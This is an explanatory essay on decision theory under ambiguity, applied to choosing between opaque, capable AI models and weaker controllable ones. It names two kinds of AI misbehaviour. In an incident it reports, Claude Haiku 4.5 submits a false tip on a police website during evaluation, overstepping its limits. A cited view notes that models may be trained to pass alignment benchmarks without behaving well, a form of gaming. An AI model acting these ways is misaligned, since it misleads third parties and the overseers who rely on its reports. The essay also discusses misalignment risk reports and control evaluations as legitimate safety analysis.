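# Ambiguity aversion in choosing between capable opaque AI models and weaker controllable ones

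## The choice, and the difference between risk and ambiguity

Organisations that adopt AI models often have to trade capability against predictability. The most capable model available may be an *opaque model*, one whose workings its user cannot inspect well enough to predict where it will fail. A weaker alternative may be a *controllable model*, whose behaviour the user can inspect, limit or correct. For example, an insurer choosing a model to settle claims might have two years of records on how often the weaker model pays out wrongly, but only the developer's test results and a few weeks of trial use for the stronger one. If the insurer chooses the weaker model, a decision theorist would suspect *ambiguity aversion*, roughly a preference for known odds over unknown odds. But an organisation can have several other reasons for making the same choice.

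Thin evidence of this kind is common. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which over 100 independent experts advised on, starts from the observation that AI systems are becoming more capable quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. The report is written for governments, which can entrench useless measures by acting early and leave people exposed by waiting for conclusive data. A single buyer has the same problem on a smaller scale, since it can take the stronger model now or go without the benefit while the evidence comes in. Testing the model first is of limited help. According to the OECD's *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, current evaluations often fail to anticipate how a model performs in real use, because scores are inflated or test conditions differ from real ones.

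### Risk and ambiguity

In everyday speech, a model's risks are the harms it might cause. Decision theorists use *risk* to mean uncertainty in which the probabilities of the outcomes are known, as with a fair die. They call uncertainty *ambiguity* when the evidence does not settle the probabilities. A possible harm can fall anywhere between the two, and it counts as a *characterised risk* once someone has used relevant evidence to estimate its probability and size within narrow bounds.

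Economists usually trace the distinction to Frank Knight, who in 1921 separated measurable "risk" from unmeasurable "uncertainty", and many still call ambiguity "Knightian uncertainty". The attribution is slightly off, because Knight was asking whether objective probabilities exist, either from theory (as with dice) or from recorded frequencies (as with house fires), as Machina and Siniscalchi (2013) explain in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*. He thought that people who had neither would still form an estimate and act on it as they would on any other odds. Ambiguity became a subject of its own because researchers questioned whether people really do this.

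The term "ambiguity" comes from Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). Ellsberg used it for a quality of a person's information about how likely events are, which depends on the amount, type and reliability of the information and on how far the sources agree. He expected to find ambiguity in the results of research and development, the performance of a new president and the tactics of an unfamiliar opponent. Under his definition, a person with plenty of data can still face ambiguity if the sources disagree.

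In *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, Gilboa and Marinacci (2011) imagined a couple, John and Lisa, both 70-year-old smokers with the same cholesterol and blood pressure readings. In May 2010 they entered the couple's details into five online calculators of heart disease risk. The calculators gave John a ten-year probability of 25%, 25%, 27%, 50% and 53%, and Lisa's results ranged from 11% to 27%. Heart disease is close to an ideal case for statistics, because there are a great many patients and their illnesses are causally independent, yet John's highest figure is about double his lowest.

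John could consider the whole range. A decision maker's *set of priors* contains all the probability distributions that they think the evidence allows; John's might contain every probability of heart disease from 25% to 53%. He could also judge some of these figures more credible than others, perhaps because he trusts one clinic's data more. The probabilities he assigns to the members of the set are *second-order weights*. Averaging the figures with these weights gives a single number again, but Ellsberg remarked that a person who has used all the evidence in this way can still ask, "How much do I really know about the problem?"

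### Expected utility and the sure-thing principle

The orthodox theory of choice has no place for that last question. Its central maxim, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets it out, is to prefer the option with the highest expected utility. A utility is a number for how much the decision maker values an outcome. To find an option's expected utility, one multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

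EU = p₁ × u(x₁) + p₂ × u(x₂) + …

where the x's are the outcomes and the p's their probabilities. With a die the probabilities come ready-made. With the weather, or an untried AI model, somebody has to supply them, and in 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage gave the most influential account of how. Savage started from preferences alone. He listed a handful of axioms for consistent preferences and proved that anyone who satisfies them behaves exactly as if they had a single probability for every event and maximised expected utility with it. So a person who accepts the axioms has no separate category of unknown odds; in their choices, at any rate, all uncertainty behaves like risk.

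Much of the argument depends on the *sure-thing principle*, the axiom that outcomes shared by two options should not affect the choice between them. Suppose the insurer is comparing two models that behave identically on motor claims and differently on household claims. If it prefers the first model when both handle motor claims well, it should still prefer the first when both handle them badly. The motor claims come out the same whichever model it picks, so they give it no reason to prefer either. Stated this way, the principle is hard to dispute, and Savage knew of almost no other principle of decision that people accepted so readily.

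Ellsberg found a case in which many people do not follow it. An urn holds 90 balls, of which thirty are black. The other sixty are red or yellow in an undisclosed proportion, so there could be anywhere from zero to sixty red balls. (In Ellsberg's original, the known colour was red and the unknown ones were black and yellow, which does not affect the argument.) Someone will draw one ball at random, and the bets pay as follows.

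| Bet | Black (30 balls) | Red | Yellow | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 | exactly 1/3 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 | between 0 and 2/3 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 | between 1/3 and 1 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 | exactly 2/3 |

Offered a choice between bets I and II, people commonly take I. Offered a choice between III and IV, the same people commonly take IV. In each pair, they pick the bet whose odds they know. But if the ball is yellow, I and II both pay nothing, and III and IV both pay $100. If the ball is not yellow, III pays the same as I, and IV pays the same as II. By the sure-thing principle, anyone who prefers I to II must therefore prefer III to IV.

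No set of probabilities can account for preferring both bet I to bet II and bet IV to bet III. If $100 has a utility of 1 and nothing has a utility of 0, and B, R and Y are the probabilities of black, red and yellow, then the expected utility of bet I is B and that of bet II is R. Preferring I therefore means that B is greater than R. Bet III has an expected utility of B + Y and bet IV has R + Y, so preferring IV means that B + Y is less than R + Y, and hence that B is less than R, which contradicts the first preference. A different utility for money would not remove the contradiction, because the bets have only two possible payments and the argument assumes only that people prefer $100 to nothing. Dislike of risk therefore cannot explain the choices either. People who make both choices are not maximising expected utility with a single probability for each colour.

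Ellsberg put his bets informally to colleagues and seminar audiences, including some of the leading decision theorists of the time, rather than running a controlled experiment. He let them reconsider after he pointed out the conflict with the axioms. Paul Samuelson and Gerard Debreu kept to the axioms. Howard Raiffa was drawn to the usual choices but felt guilty about it. Others broke the axioms and were content to keep doing so, including Savage, at least on the one occasion when Ellsberg tested him. Machina and Siniscalchi note that later experiments have confirmed the usual pattern. They call people who are indifferent within each pair ambiguity neutral and people who choose II and III ambiguity loving, so aversion is only one possible attitude, and whether it is defensible is disputed separately.

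Someone can violate the sure-thing principle without being ambiguity averse, though. In a problem that the economist Maurice Allais devised in 1953, a prize depends on which of a hundred tickets comes up, so every probability is known. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last one. When the $2,400 on those 66 tickets is replaced with nothing in both options, many of the same people switch to the gamble. An outcome shared by both options has changed their choice, but they can still be described as having ordinary probabilities and an unorthodox attitude to risk. The typical choices in the urn problem do not fit any probabilities at all, which is the mark of ambiguity aversion on Machina and Siniscalchi's account.

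It is reasonable to treat red and yellow as equally likely in the urn, since nothing favours either colour. Gilboa and Marinacci argue that real problems seldom have such symmetry. The planet either will or won't warm by four degrees in ten years, but nobody would put the chance at 50% for that reason. In their view, we know too much about most real problems to assign equal odds and too little to settle on one probability. The buyer of an opaque AI model is in the same position, knowing enough to rule out a 50% chance of disaster but perhaps not enough to say whether the chance is nearer 1% or 15%.

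### Two models in numbers

The example below uses invented figures to illustrate the rest of the argument. They cover one year of use, in units that could be thousands of pounds.

Model W, the weaker, controllable model, brings a benefit of 60 and has a known 2% chance of causing a loss of 500. Model C, the more capable, opaque one, brings a benefit of 100 and might cause the same loss, but the evidence only puts the probability of that loss, p, between 1% and 15%. The benefit arrives whether or not the loss does, so a year with Model W ends at +60 or −440, and a year with Model C at +100 or −400. For now, let each unit of value count equally, so that expected utility equals expected value. Model W is then worth 60 − 0.02 × 500 = 50, and Model C is worth 100 − 500p.

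| Model | Probability of the loss | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| W | 2% | 50 |
| C | 1% | 95 |
| C | 5% | 75 |
| C | 10% | 50 |
| C | 15% | 25 |

The break-even point is p = 10%. Model C is the better choice below it, by a wide margin at the low end, and Model W is the better choice above it. C is better over most of the range, and the rules theorists have proposed for choosing under ambiguity differ mainly in how much weight they give to values between 10% and 15%.

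An organisation might feel able to say more than that p lies in a range. Suppose it takes three values as representative and gives them second-order weights of 0.6 for p = 1%, 0.3 for p = 5% and 0.1 for p = 15%. Weighting the three expected values gives

0.6 × 95 + 0.3 × 75 + 0.1 × 25 = 82.

Averaging the probabilities first gives the same answer. The weighted average of p is 3.6%, and 100 − 0.036 × 500 is again 82. Someone who follows Savage would stop there and choose C, which is ahead by 32. They would make the same decision if the 3.6% were a failure rate measured over years of records instead of an average of three quite different possibilities.

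An organisation is ambiguity averse, as the term is used here, if it prefers known odds to unknown odds by more than expected value and risk aversion explain. One that accepts those weights, values money linearly and still chooses Model W meets this definition. The main difficulty in applying it is showing that expected value and risk aversion don't explain the choice.

### Other reasons for choosing the weaker model

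Suppose Model C's failure costs 2,000 instead of 500, perhaps because the stronger model would handle larger claims, while everything else, including the weights, stays the same. Model C's expected value falls to 100 − 0.036 × 2,000 = 28, below Model W's 50, and the break-even probability falls from 10% to 2.5%. An organisation that is indifferent to ambiguity and chooses by expected value now picks W, so caution towards a capable and poorly understood model doesn't prove ambiguity aversion. With these weights, the switch comes at a loss of about 1,390. Many arguments for holding back from a powerful model may amount to a belief that the true loss is above some such threshold. If so, they don't depend on a special theory of unknown odds, and the debate should be about the size of the loss.

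Risk aversion, unlike ambiguity aversion, applies even when the odds are known. If long testing had established Model C's failure rate at exactly 9%, with the loss back at 500, there would be no ambiguity left, and C's expected value of 55 would still be slightly better than W's 50. But a firm with thin reserves may care more about ending the year 400 down than about ending it 100 up. If it counts every unit below zero twice, Model W scores 0.98 × 60 − 0.02 × 880 = 41.2 and Model C scores 0.91 × 100 − 0.09 × 800 = 19. The firm then maximises expected utility by choosing W, because its utility function is steeper for losses than for gains.

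Risk aversion of this kind could explain little of a refusal of Model C in the original example. With an average failure probability of 3.6%, the same loss-doubling firm scores C at 67.6, still well above W's 41.2. The firm would have to multiply losses by nearly seven before W came out ahead, and by then both models would score below zero, so it would do better to buy neither. Risk aversion has so little effect here because W carries a possible loss of the same size. It explains a preference for the weaker model much more easily when the stronger one can do greater damage.

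A refusal may also come from pessimism. An organisation that puts weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 on the three values of p gets an average of 11.6%, values Model C at 42 and is consistent in choosing W. A single choice cannot distinguish this from ambiguity aversion, which is why Ellsberg asked about bets in pairs. In his other example, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio. Most people would rather draw from the known urn whichever colour wins. Someone who only suspected that the unknown urn was short of red would gladly bet on black from it. Letting people see a small sample from the unknown urn, say two red balls and two black, made them a little less reluctant but hardly changed the pattern.

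The same test works for Model C, at least on paper. The organisation's managers first choose between a prize if the model causes its loss within the year and a lottery with a known 5% chance of the same prize. They then choose between the prize if the model does not cause the loss and a lottery with a known 95% chance. Pessimists who believe the chance of the loss is 11.6% will bet on the failure in the first case and take the lottery in the second. Ambiguity-averse managers take the lottery both times, which would imply that they think the failure both less and more likely than 5%. No sensible board would offer these bets in practice, because managers would gain a stake in the failure of their own software. The thought experiment is still useful in private, because people have to say whether they think the danger is high or only that they do not know how high it is.

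None of this covers *unawareness*, where the outcome that matters is one nobody has thought of. People who bet on the urn do not know how the sixty balls divide between red and yellow, but they do know that every ball is black, red or yellow. The economist George Shackle, whose work of the 1940s Machina and Siniscalchi describe, thought that outside gambling people often do not know everything that might happen. He considered ordinary probability unsuitable for such cases because probabilities must add up to one, so any probability given to a new possibility must be taken from the old ones. He wanted a measure that could admit a new hypothesis without making any existing one less credible, and he proposed the degree of surprise a person would feel if the hypothesis turned out to be true. If four equally good candidates apply for a post, each has a one-quarter probability of being appointed,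 and if eight apply, each has one eighth, but in neither case would the appointment of any particular candidate be surprising.

Like the urn, the example of the two models has a known set of outcomes, since Model C either causes a loss of 500 or does not. But suppose the insurer has asked only how often the model will overpay, and has never considered that a court might treat its letters to claimants as admissions of liability. Widening the range for p does not account for this possibility, because p is the probability of a different event. The possibility is missing from the calculation until a lawyer raises it. It then becomes an ordinary case of ambiguity, with a loss that somebody can try to estimate and a probability that may stay vague. An organisation may reasonably hold back from an opaque model because it suspects there are failures it cannot name. A method that starts from a set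 of priors can account for that suspicion only if someone adds a catch-all entry for "anything else" and guesses the loss, perhaps without any evidence.

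## What makes a model's risks known or unknown

People know the risks of some opaque models quite precisely, and the risks of some simple models hardly at all. Even so, an organisation that fears failures it cannot name will usually give the model's opacity or power as the reason. To keep the arithmetic simple, the numerical example makes Model W weak, controllable and well understood, and Model C capable, hard to control and poorly understood, but real models can combine these properties in other ways.

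### Four separate properties

A model's capability is how well it performs the tasks its user gives it, which is separate from whether the user can inspect or correct it. Whether the model's risk is characterised depends on the evidence people have about it, so the risk can become better or less well characterised while the model stays the same.

An insurer could encounter a model that has any one of the four properties without the other three. Inspecting a model is a form of control, but it is also the opposite of opacity. To keep these two properties separate, "controllable" in the table means only that a user can limit or correct the model.

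| Example | Capable | Opaque | Controllable | Risk characterised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An accurate pricing formula, published in full but locked into a supplier's new product | Yes | No | No | No |
| A poor neural network for sorting letters, locked into the same new product | No | Yes | No | No |
| Twenty rules for small claims that a clerk wrote last week | No | No | Yes | No |
| A crude fraud threshold, published but fixed inside old card terminals, with ten years of error counts | No | No | No | Yes |

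Nobody has counted how often the clerk's rules are wrong, but they feel safe because anyone can read and change them. People can also make the opposite mistake and assume that an opaque model's risks are unknown. A bank might have used one neural network for ten years to read the handwriting on cheques. The network computes its answers with thousands of numerical weights that nobody set by hand, and no one at the bank could explain how they pick out a seven. But the risk is known, because the bank has records of how many cheques the network misreads and what the errors cost.

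Control can also make up for missing knowledge. Suppose the insurer has a clerk approve every large payment that Model C proposes, which limits the possible loss to 200 instead of 500. Model C is then worth 100 − 200p, which is still 70 if p is 15%, against 50 for Model W. The insurer can therefore choose Model C without learning more about p, as long as the clerk costs no more than 20 a year. But if the clerk is busy and approves payments without checking them, the loss could still be 500.

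### The pneumonia models

In the mid-1990s, researchers on a large medical project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the patients at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that neural networks were the most accurate models the project could train. But the researchers chose logistic regression, an older statistical method that adds up one weight for each fact about the patient.

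They measured accuracy by AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On one dataset the neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77, so on average the network would rank 14 of 100 such pairs in the wrong order and the regression 23. On a second dataset the network's lead was only about 0.02, or two pairs in 100. The accuracy lost by refusing the network therefore depended heavily on the patients being assessed.

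A third method learned explicit rules. It was less accurate than the networks, but people could read what it had learned, and one of its rules was that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) recalls taking the rule to the doctors at the next project meeting. They consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, but after some thought they said the pattern was probably real. Asthmatics notice breathing trouble early, so they see a doctor sooner, and hospitals often send them straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

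The rule correctly described past patients, but using it to decide admissions could have killed people, because a hospital that followed it would send asthmatics home without the care that had kept earlier asthmatic patients alive. No accuracy test on the existing data could have exposed the problem. Doctors had treated patients in the test set the same way as those in the training set, so a model that had learned the asthma pattern would have scored better for it. The project had good evidence of how well the networks predicted deaths under existing care, but almost none about deaths if hospitals used the networks to decide whom to admit. Collecting that evidence would have meant changing patients' treatment to see what happened, which, as Caruana and colleagues point out, is usually unethical.

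If the rule-based system had learned that asthma was protective, the networks had surely learned it too. The researchers knew several ways to fix this, such as retraining the network on data without asthmatics, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else needed fixing. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also receive urgent treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk and advised sending them home. Logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but someone could find its weight for asthma and change it.

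This worry falls somewhere between ambiguity and unawareness. The researchers knew the type of fault to expect, since any group that doctors treat urgently will look safer than it is, but they could not list the groups. Later evidence supported the worry. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues reanalyzed the second dataset with a newer kind of readable model. It predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease and those with a history of chest pain, probably for the same reason as with asthma. Caruana later added heart disease to these examples, and he believes the 1990s network had learned these patterns too.

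The same discovery also shows a limit of readable models, because inspecting a model helps only with the faults that somebody notices. The project had readable models all along, but nobody recognised the other patterns for about twenty years. Caruana's explanation is that the rule-based system happened not to produce rules about chest pain or heart disease.

The researchers may have been ambiguity averse, but they could also have thought that further faults were likely and that avoiding a needless death mattered more than improving many rankings. Anyone who maximises expected utility could have agreed. In hindsight, further faults do look likely, so the case is weaker evidence of ambiguity aversion than it first seems. It is better evidence that a model can score well on tests and still be risky to use.

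A model's risks also depend on its use. Caruana points out that an insurance company setting aside money for future claims would want to keep the asthma pattern, because it makes the forecasts more accurate and nobody's treatment depends on them. The same network would be harmless for that purpose but dangerous in a hospital. So a buyer who asks whether a model's risks are known has to say what the model is for.

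### Does accuracy still cost intelligibility?

The newer model was a generalised additive model with pairwise interactions. It gives each patient a risk score by simple addition:

risk score = baseline + f(age) + f(asthma) + … + f(age, cancer) + …

A doctor can view each f as a graph or, for a pair of facts, as a coloured map. The score is the logarithm of the odds of death. In this dataset, where nearly 11% of the 14,199 patients died, a fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point. One point raises a patient's risk from 10% to about 23%. Because each f is a separate term, an expert who distrusts the asthma graph can redraw or delete it without changing the others.

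Caruana and colleagues compared this model with logistic regression and with two opaque methods, random forests and LogitBoost, which combine many decision trees. They also tried a larger problem, predicting which patients would be back in hospital within 30 days.

| Model | Readable | AUC, pneumonia | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model with pairs | Yes | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
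| Random forests | No | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost | No | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The readable model was the most accurate on pneumonia and nearly tied for first on readmission. According to Caruana, it was also as accurate as the best networks from the original project. On these data, then, the supposed trade-off between accuracy and intelligibility was a limit of the methods available in the 1990s. A hospital that assumed the trade-off was permanent would have spent twenty years choosing between a less accurate model and a less intelligible one.

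Some of the trade-off returns when a model has too many terms for anyone to read, even if each term is readable on its own. The pneumonia model has 56 terms, and a doctor with some patience could look through all of them. The readmission model started from 3,956 facts about each patient and ended up with 4,456 terms. Caruana and colleagues showed only the six terms that added most to the risk of each of three patients. This explains a single prediction rather well, but it is a poor way to find a fault that affects a group of patients nobody has thought to look at, which was the original worry.

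The result also does not carry over to the AI models that organisations are now buying. Additive models need a table whose columns already mean something, like age or temperature. Language models work on raw text, and for tasks like writing code or answering a customer's letter, there is still no readable model of similar ability to choose instead. Even the developers do not fully understand their own models. In an August 2026 safety report, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defined misbehaviour as what a person with full understanding of the model would object to, and added that such understanding might require interpretability tools "that may not currently exist".

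### Better aligned and more dangerous

An AI model is *aligned* to the extent that it behaves as its developer and users intend, and *misaligned* to the extent that it doesn't. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a new model, to a restricted group of organisations and described it as its best aligned model so far. Anthropic also said the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released.

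These statements are compatible, because alignment as Anthropic measures it mostly reflects how often a model misbehaves, whereas risk also depends on how much damage the misbehaviour does. The August report, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, splits risk into three factors: the probability that something goes wrong, the expected harm if it does, and the share of that harm that nobody prevents. Suppose an older model does something seriously wrong in ten of every million tasks, causing an average of 1 unit of harm each time, and its successor does so in only four, causing an average of 5 units. If safeguards stop the same share of the harm in both cases, the successor poses twice the risk even though it misbehaves 60% less often.

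Each failure tends to do more harm as models become more capable, for two reasons. A more capable model can do more harm with the same access, and its users give it more access because it is capable. People give an assistant that often makes mistakes small jobs and supervise it closely, but once it becomes reliable they let it work for hours on important systems. An organisation can limit the second effect, because it can install a better model without widening its permissions.

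The frequency of a model's failures is also easier to know than their severity. Testers can count how often a model misbehaves on thousands of trial tasks, but until a rare failure happens, they can only judge how much harm it would do in a real company, with real permissions. So there may be plenty of evidence about the frequency of a new model's failures but little about their severity, and an excellent alignment score mainly adds to the evidence about frequency.

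### What "low risk" means

In its *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August and covering the period up to 15 July, Anthropic tried to describe how well it knows such risks. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low. In February it had rated the risk as very low, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* noted.

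The argument behind the rating has eight claims and separates misalignment that Anthropic knows about from misalignment it does not. Anthropic considers the expected harm from the known kind low. It thinks severe misalignment that is unknown and pervasive, appearing across a broad range of situations, is very unlikely. It also thinks the expected harm from severe misalignment that appears only in particular contexts is low, but it is less confident of this. The difference in confidence makes sense because testing is much more likely to find a fault that appears in many situations.

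The claims together imply that the risk is very low, but Anthropic rated it low "due to increased uncertainty". The higher rating could reflect ambiguity aversion, but ordinary averaging over the possibility of error could also explain it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the argument implies a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe, but there is a 5% chance that the argument is wrong, in which case the true figure is 1 in 100. The weighted average is about 6 in 10,000, so doubt about the argument raises the estimate about sixfold without any aversion to unknown odds. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who objected to several of the claims, said he would have made the same adjustment even if he had accepted them all.

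Mowshowitz's main objection concerns unawareness. Anthropic explained why each of eight specific pathways to catastrophe was unlikely to succeed. Mowshowitz thought the list useful but did not accept that ruling out those eight rules out everything else. He argued that people who have planned for eight dangers will have good answers to them, so those answers are poor evidence of how they would cope with a danger they had not expected.

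The rating covers little of a buyer's own risk. The section is about catastrophic harm, and its definition of misalignment excludes honest mistakes. If an insurer's model misreads a policy and pays the wrong claimant, the error is neither catastrophic harm nor misalignment under that definition. Anthropic's "low" rating would therefore be consistent with any value of p between 1% and 15% in the numerical example.

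In October, the evaluation group METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or blacked out passages but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

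So the reviewers and Anthropic had roughly the same best guess but disagreed about how much evidence supported it. Their disagreement was about Ellsberg's question of how much one really knows about the problem. A standard expected-utility calculation leaves this out because it uses only the best guess. The reviewers' view also implies that the known part of the risk is known because the model is weak. If a model is safe mainly because it could not do great harm even if it tried, that assurance does not carry over to a stronger successor.

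METR had used this kind of reason before. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4, a much earlier model, was low, partly because of experience with previous models and partly because of what Opus 4 could not do. Evaluators can keep using this argument only if they can say what a model cannot do, which has become harder. When METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks that June, the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and the tasks were too easy to put an upper bound on its abilities. METR still judged the model a roughly on-trend advance and thought it probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgment on background trends and some information from Anthropic as well as on the tests.

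In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that the wider field has no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to bound the risk with confidence even over a few months. She also thinks it is hard to tell whether good scores on alignment benchmarks reflect good behaviour or training that taught the model to pass them.

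Some of the missing knowledge exists but is private. METR's evaluators had far more access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concerns a different danger, that AI might speed up AI research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. So a developer can understand a risk better than its customers do. A customer then has to decide how far to trust a summary, much as John did with five calculators whose patient records he had never seen. Even with access, researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained quite uncertain about much of the redacted material, which had several plausible interpretations.

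### Small and familiar models

If limited capability is the main reason a model's risk is low, a cautious buyer can fairly infer that a small, familiar model is a safe choice for avoiding catastrophic harm. Such a model can still cause ordinary harm, as an incident with Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models, showed in the summer of 2026.

On 18 July, Anthropic had the model make up example tasks and carry them out on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The model filled in the tip form and falsely indicated that it might have information about a case. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story, the site's records marked the tip as spam and it never reached the police. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, more than eleven weeks later.

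Filling in a web form takes little skill, and the failure needed only a loosely defined task and a live internet connection. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this incident among several and sorts the behaviour into four categories, one of which is submitting a sensitive form on a real website when the model should not have. Anthropic judged that all these cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than some cybersecurity incidents it had reported earlier in the year.

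That judgement is fair about the damage, and one harmless tip is no evidence that small models are as dangerous as large ones. But it is evidence against assuming that a weaker model's risks are known because it is weaker. Haiku 4.5 had been on the market since October 2025, so customers had months of experience with it, but hardly any of that experience can have involved the model inventing tasks for itself on strangers' websites, which is what it was doing when it failed. The pneumonia models had the same problem, because their data covered thousands of patients but none whose care had depended on a prediction.

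The delay in noticing failures can also make a model's risk look better known than it is, because an organisation that hasn't noticed a failure will record a success. Suppose Model W's 2% loss rate comes from such a record, and people notice only half of the losses in the year they occur. The true rate is then 4%, and Model W is worth 40 instead of 50.

### When a record of use narrows the range

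Experience with a model reduces ambiguity under the right conditions, but this can take many years. One way to narrow a set of priors is to drop every value of p that would have given the observed record less than, say, a 5% chance. Suppose the insurer uses Model C for two years without a loss. If p were 15%, the chance of two clean years would be 0.85 × 0.85, or 72%, so the insurer cannot drop even this worst value. It would need 19 clean years to rule out 15%, and 29 to rule out 10%, the break-even point with Model W.

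An insurer that uses second-order weights learns a little faster, but mostly from losses. With the weights used earlier, its average for p starts at 3.6%. Two years without a loss raise the weight on 1% slightly and lower the average to 3.2%. A single loss in the first year would raise it to 8.5%, because a loss is fifteen times as likely at 15% as at 1%. Even then, Model C would be worth 57.5, more than Model W.

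Pooling the records of 29 insurers gives 29 years of evidence in one year only if their losses are independent, as the illnesses of heart patients are. But copies of one AI model share every fault. If a certain wording in a claim form makes the model fail, it may fail at all 29 firms in the month that wording comes into use, and until then all 29 records will be clean. In the worst case, the pooled record provides little more evidence than one firm's.

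Suppliers also replace their models, often within a year, and an organisation must then decide how much of the old model's record applies to the new one. Anthropic makes this kind of inference when it cites experience with its earlier models as one reason to think unknown, pervasive misalignment is unlikely. But the Anthropic report lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. The inference is reasonable for a small revision but weak for a large jump, and weakest for a buyer who moves to a much stronger model to do something the old one could not.

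A track record is most informative about risk when errors are frequent and visible and the task is stable. If Model W has settled 100,000 claims over two years and paid 2% of them wrongly, the insurer can put the error rate between about 1.9% and 2.1%, and can expect it to stay there while the claims stay similar. The loss of 500 in the numerical example is much rarer, happening on average once in fifty years if its annual chance is 2%. By the same 5% test, it would take 149 years without such a loss to establish from experience alone that the annual chance is below 2%. An insurer that claims to know this figure must have got it some other way, perhaps by adding up the largest payments the controls would let through and estimating how often each control fails. This analysis is usually easier for the controls on a simple model, which is a better reason to call Model W's risk known than its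 two years of service.

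## Maxmin: judging each model by its worst plausible odds

The insurer now has one figure for Model W that it is willing to use, a 2% chance of the loss, and only a range for Model C. A cautious way to choose is to work out each model's expected value at every probability in the range, note the lowest, and pick the model whose lowest value is higher. Economists call this rule *maxmin expected utility*. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, gave it the form and justification that most later work uses, and the paper appeared in a journal in 1989. They score an option f as

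V(f) = the minimum of E_P[u(f)] over every P in the set of priors.

Here E_P[u(f)] is the option's expected utility if the distribution P is right. Model W has a 2% chance of the loss under every distribution in the set, so it scores 50. Model C does worst at p = 15%, where it scores 25. The insurer should therefore pick W.

The rule also yields the usual choices in Ellsberg's 90-ball urn. The lowest chance of winning is 1/3 for bet I and 0 for bet II, so someone who follows maxmin picks I. They also pick bet IV over bet III, because the lowest chances there are 2/3 and 1/3. These figures come from evaluating bet II as if none of the sixty balls of unknown color were red, and bet III as if all of them were.

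The worst odds are different from the worst outcome, and confusing them would reverse the choice of model. A bad year ends at −440 with Model W and at −400 with Model C, so someone who ignored probabilities and compared only the worst outcomes would choose C. This cruder rule is usually called maximin. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, discusses the standard objection that it requires infinite aversion to risk. Suppose one option has a 99.9999% chance of great wealth and a 0.0001% chance of a terrible outcome, while another has a 60% chance of a very bad outcome and a 40% chance of one just short of terrible. Maximin favours the second option, which seems absurd. Sunstein answers that maximin is a rule for cases where nobody knows the probabilities. The objection is weaker against maxmin expected utility, which uses known probabilities in the ordinary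 way and takes a minimum only over the unknown ones.

### The axioms

Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from conditions on preferences, as Savage had done for expected utility. They used a framework from 1963 in which an option is like a bet on a horse race that pays out in spins of a roulette wheel. Only the wheel's odds are known, and an option specifies which spin the person gets for each winning horse. Options can therefore be mixed. In a half-and-half mixture, a fair coin decides which of two options pays, whichever horse wins.

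Four of the six axioms are conventional. The person can rank any two options, and the rankings are transitive. If one option is at least as good as another whichever horse wins, it is at least as good overall. Preferences do not jump when a mixture changes slightly, and the person prefers some option to another.

The fifth axiom is a weaker version of *independence*, a close relative of the sure-thing principle. Independence requires that if someone likes one option at least as much as another, mixing both with the same third option does not change the order. Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, give an example in which a reasonable person might violate this requirement. Restated with Ellsberg's unknown urn, the example has one ticket that pays if the ball is red and another that pays if it is black. A person with no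 information about the urn might call the tickets equally good. Suppose each ticket is then mixed equally with the red ticket. The red ticket mixed with itself is still the red ticket, but the black ticket mixed with the red one wins half the time whatever the urn holds. The person may well prefer this second mixture, but independence requires indifference.

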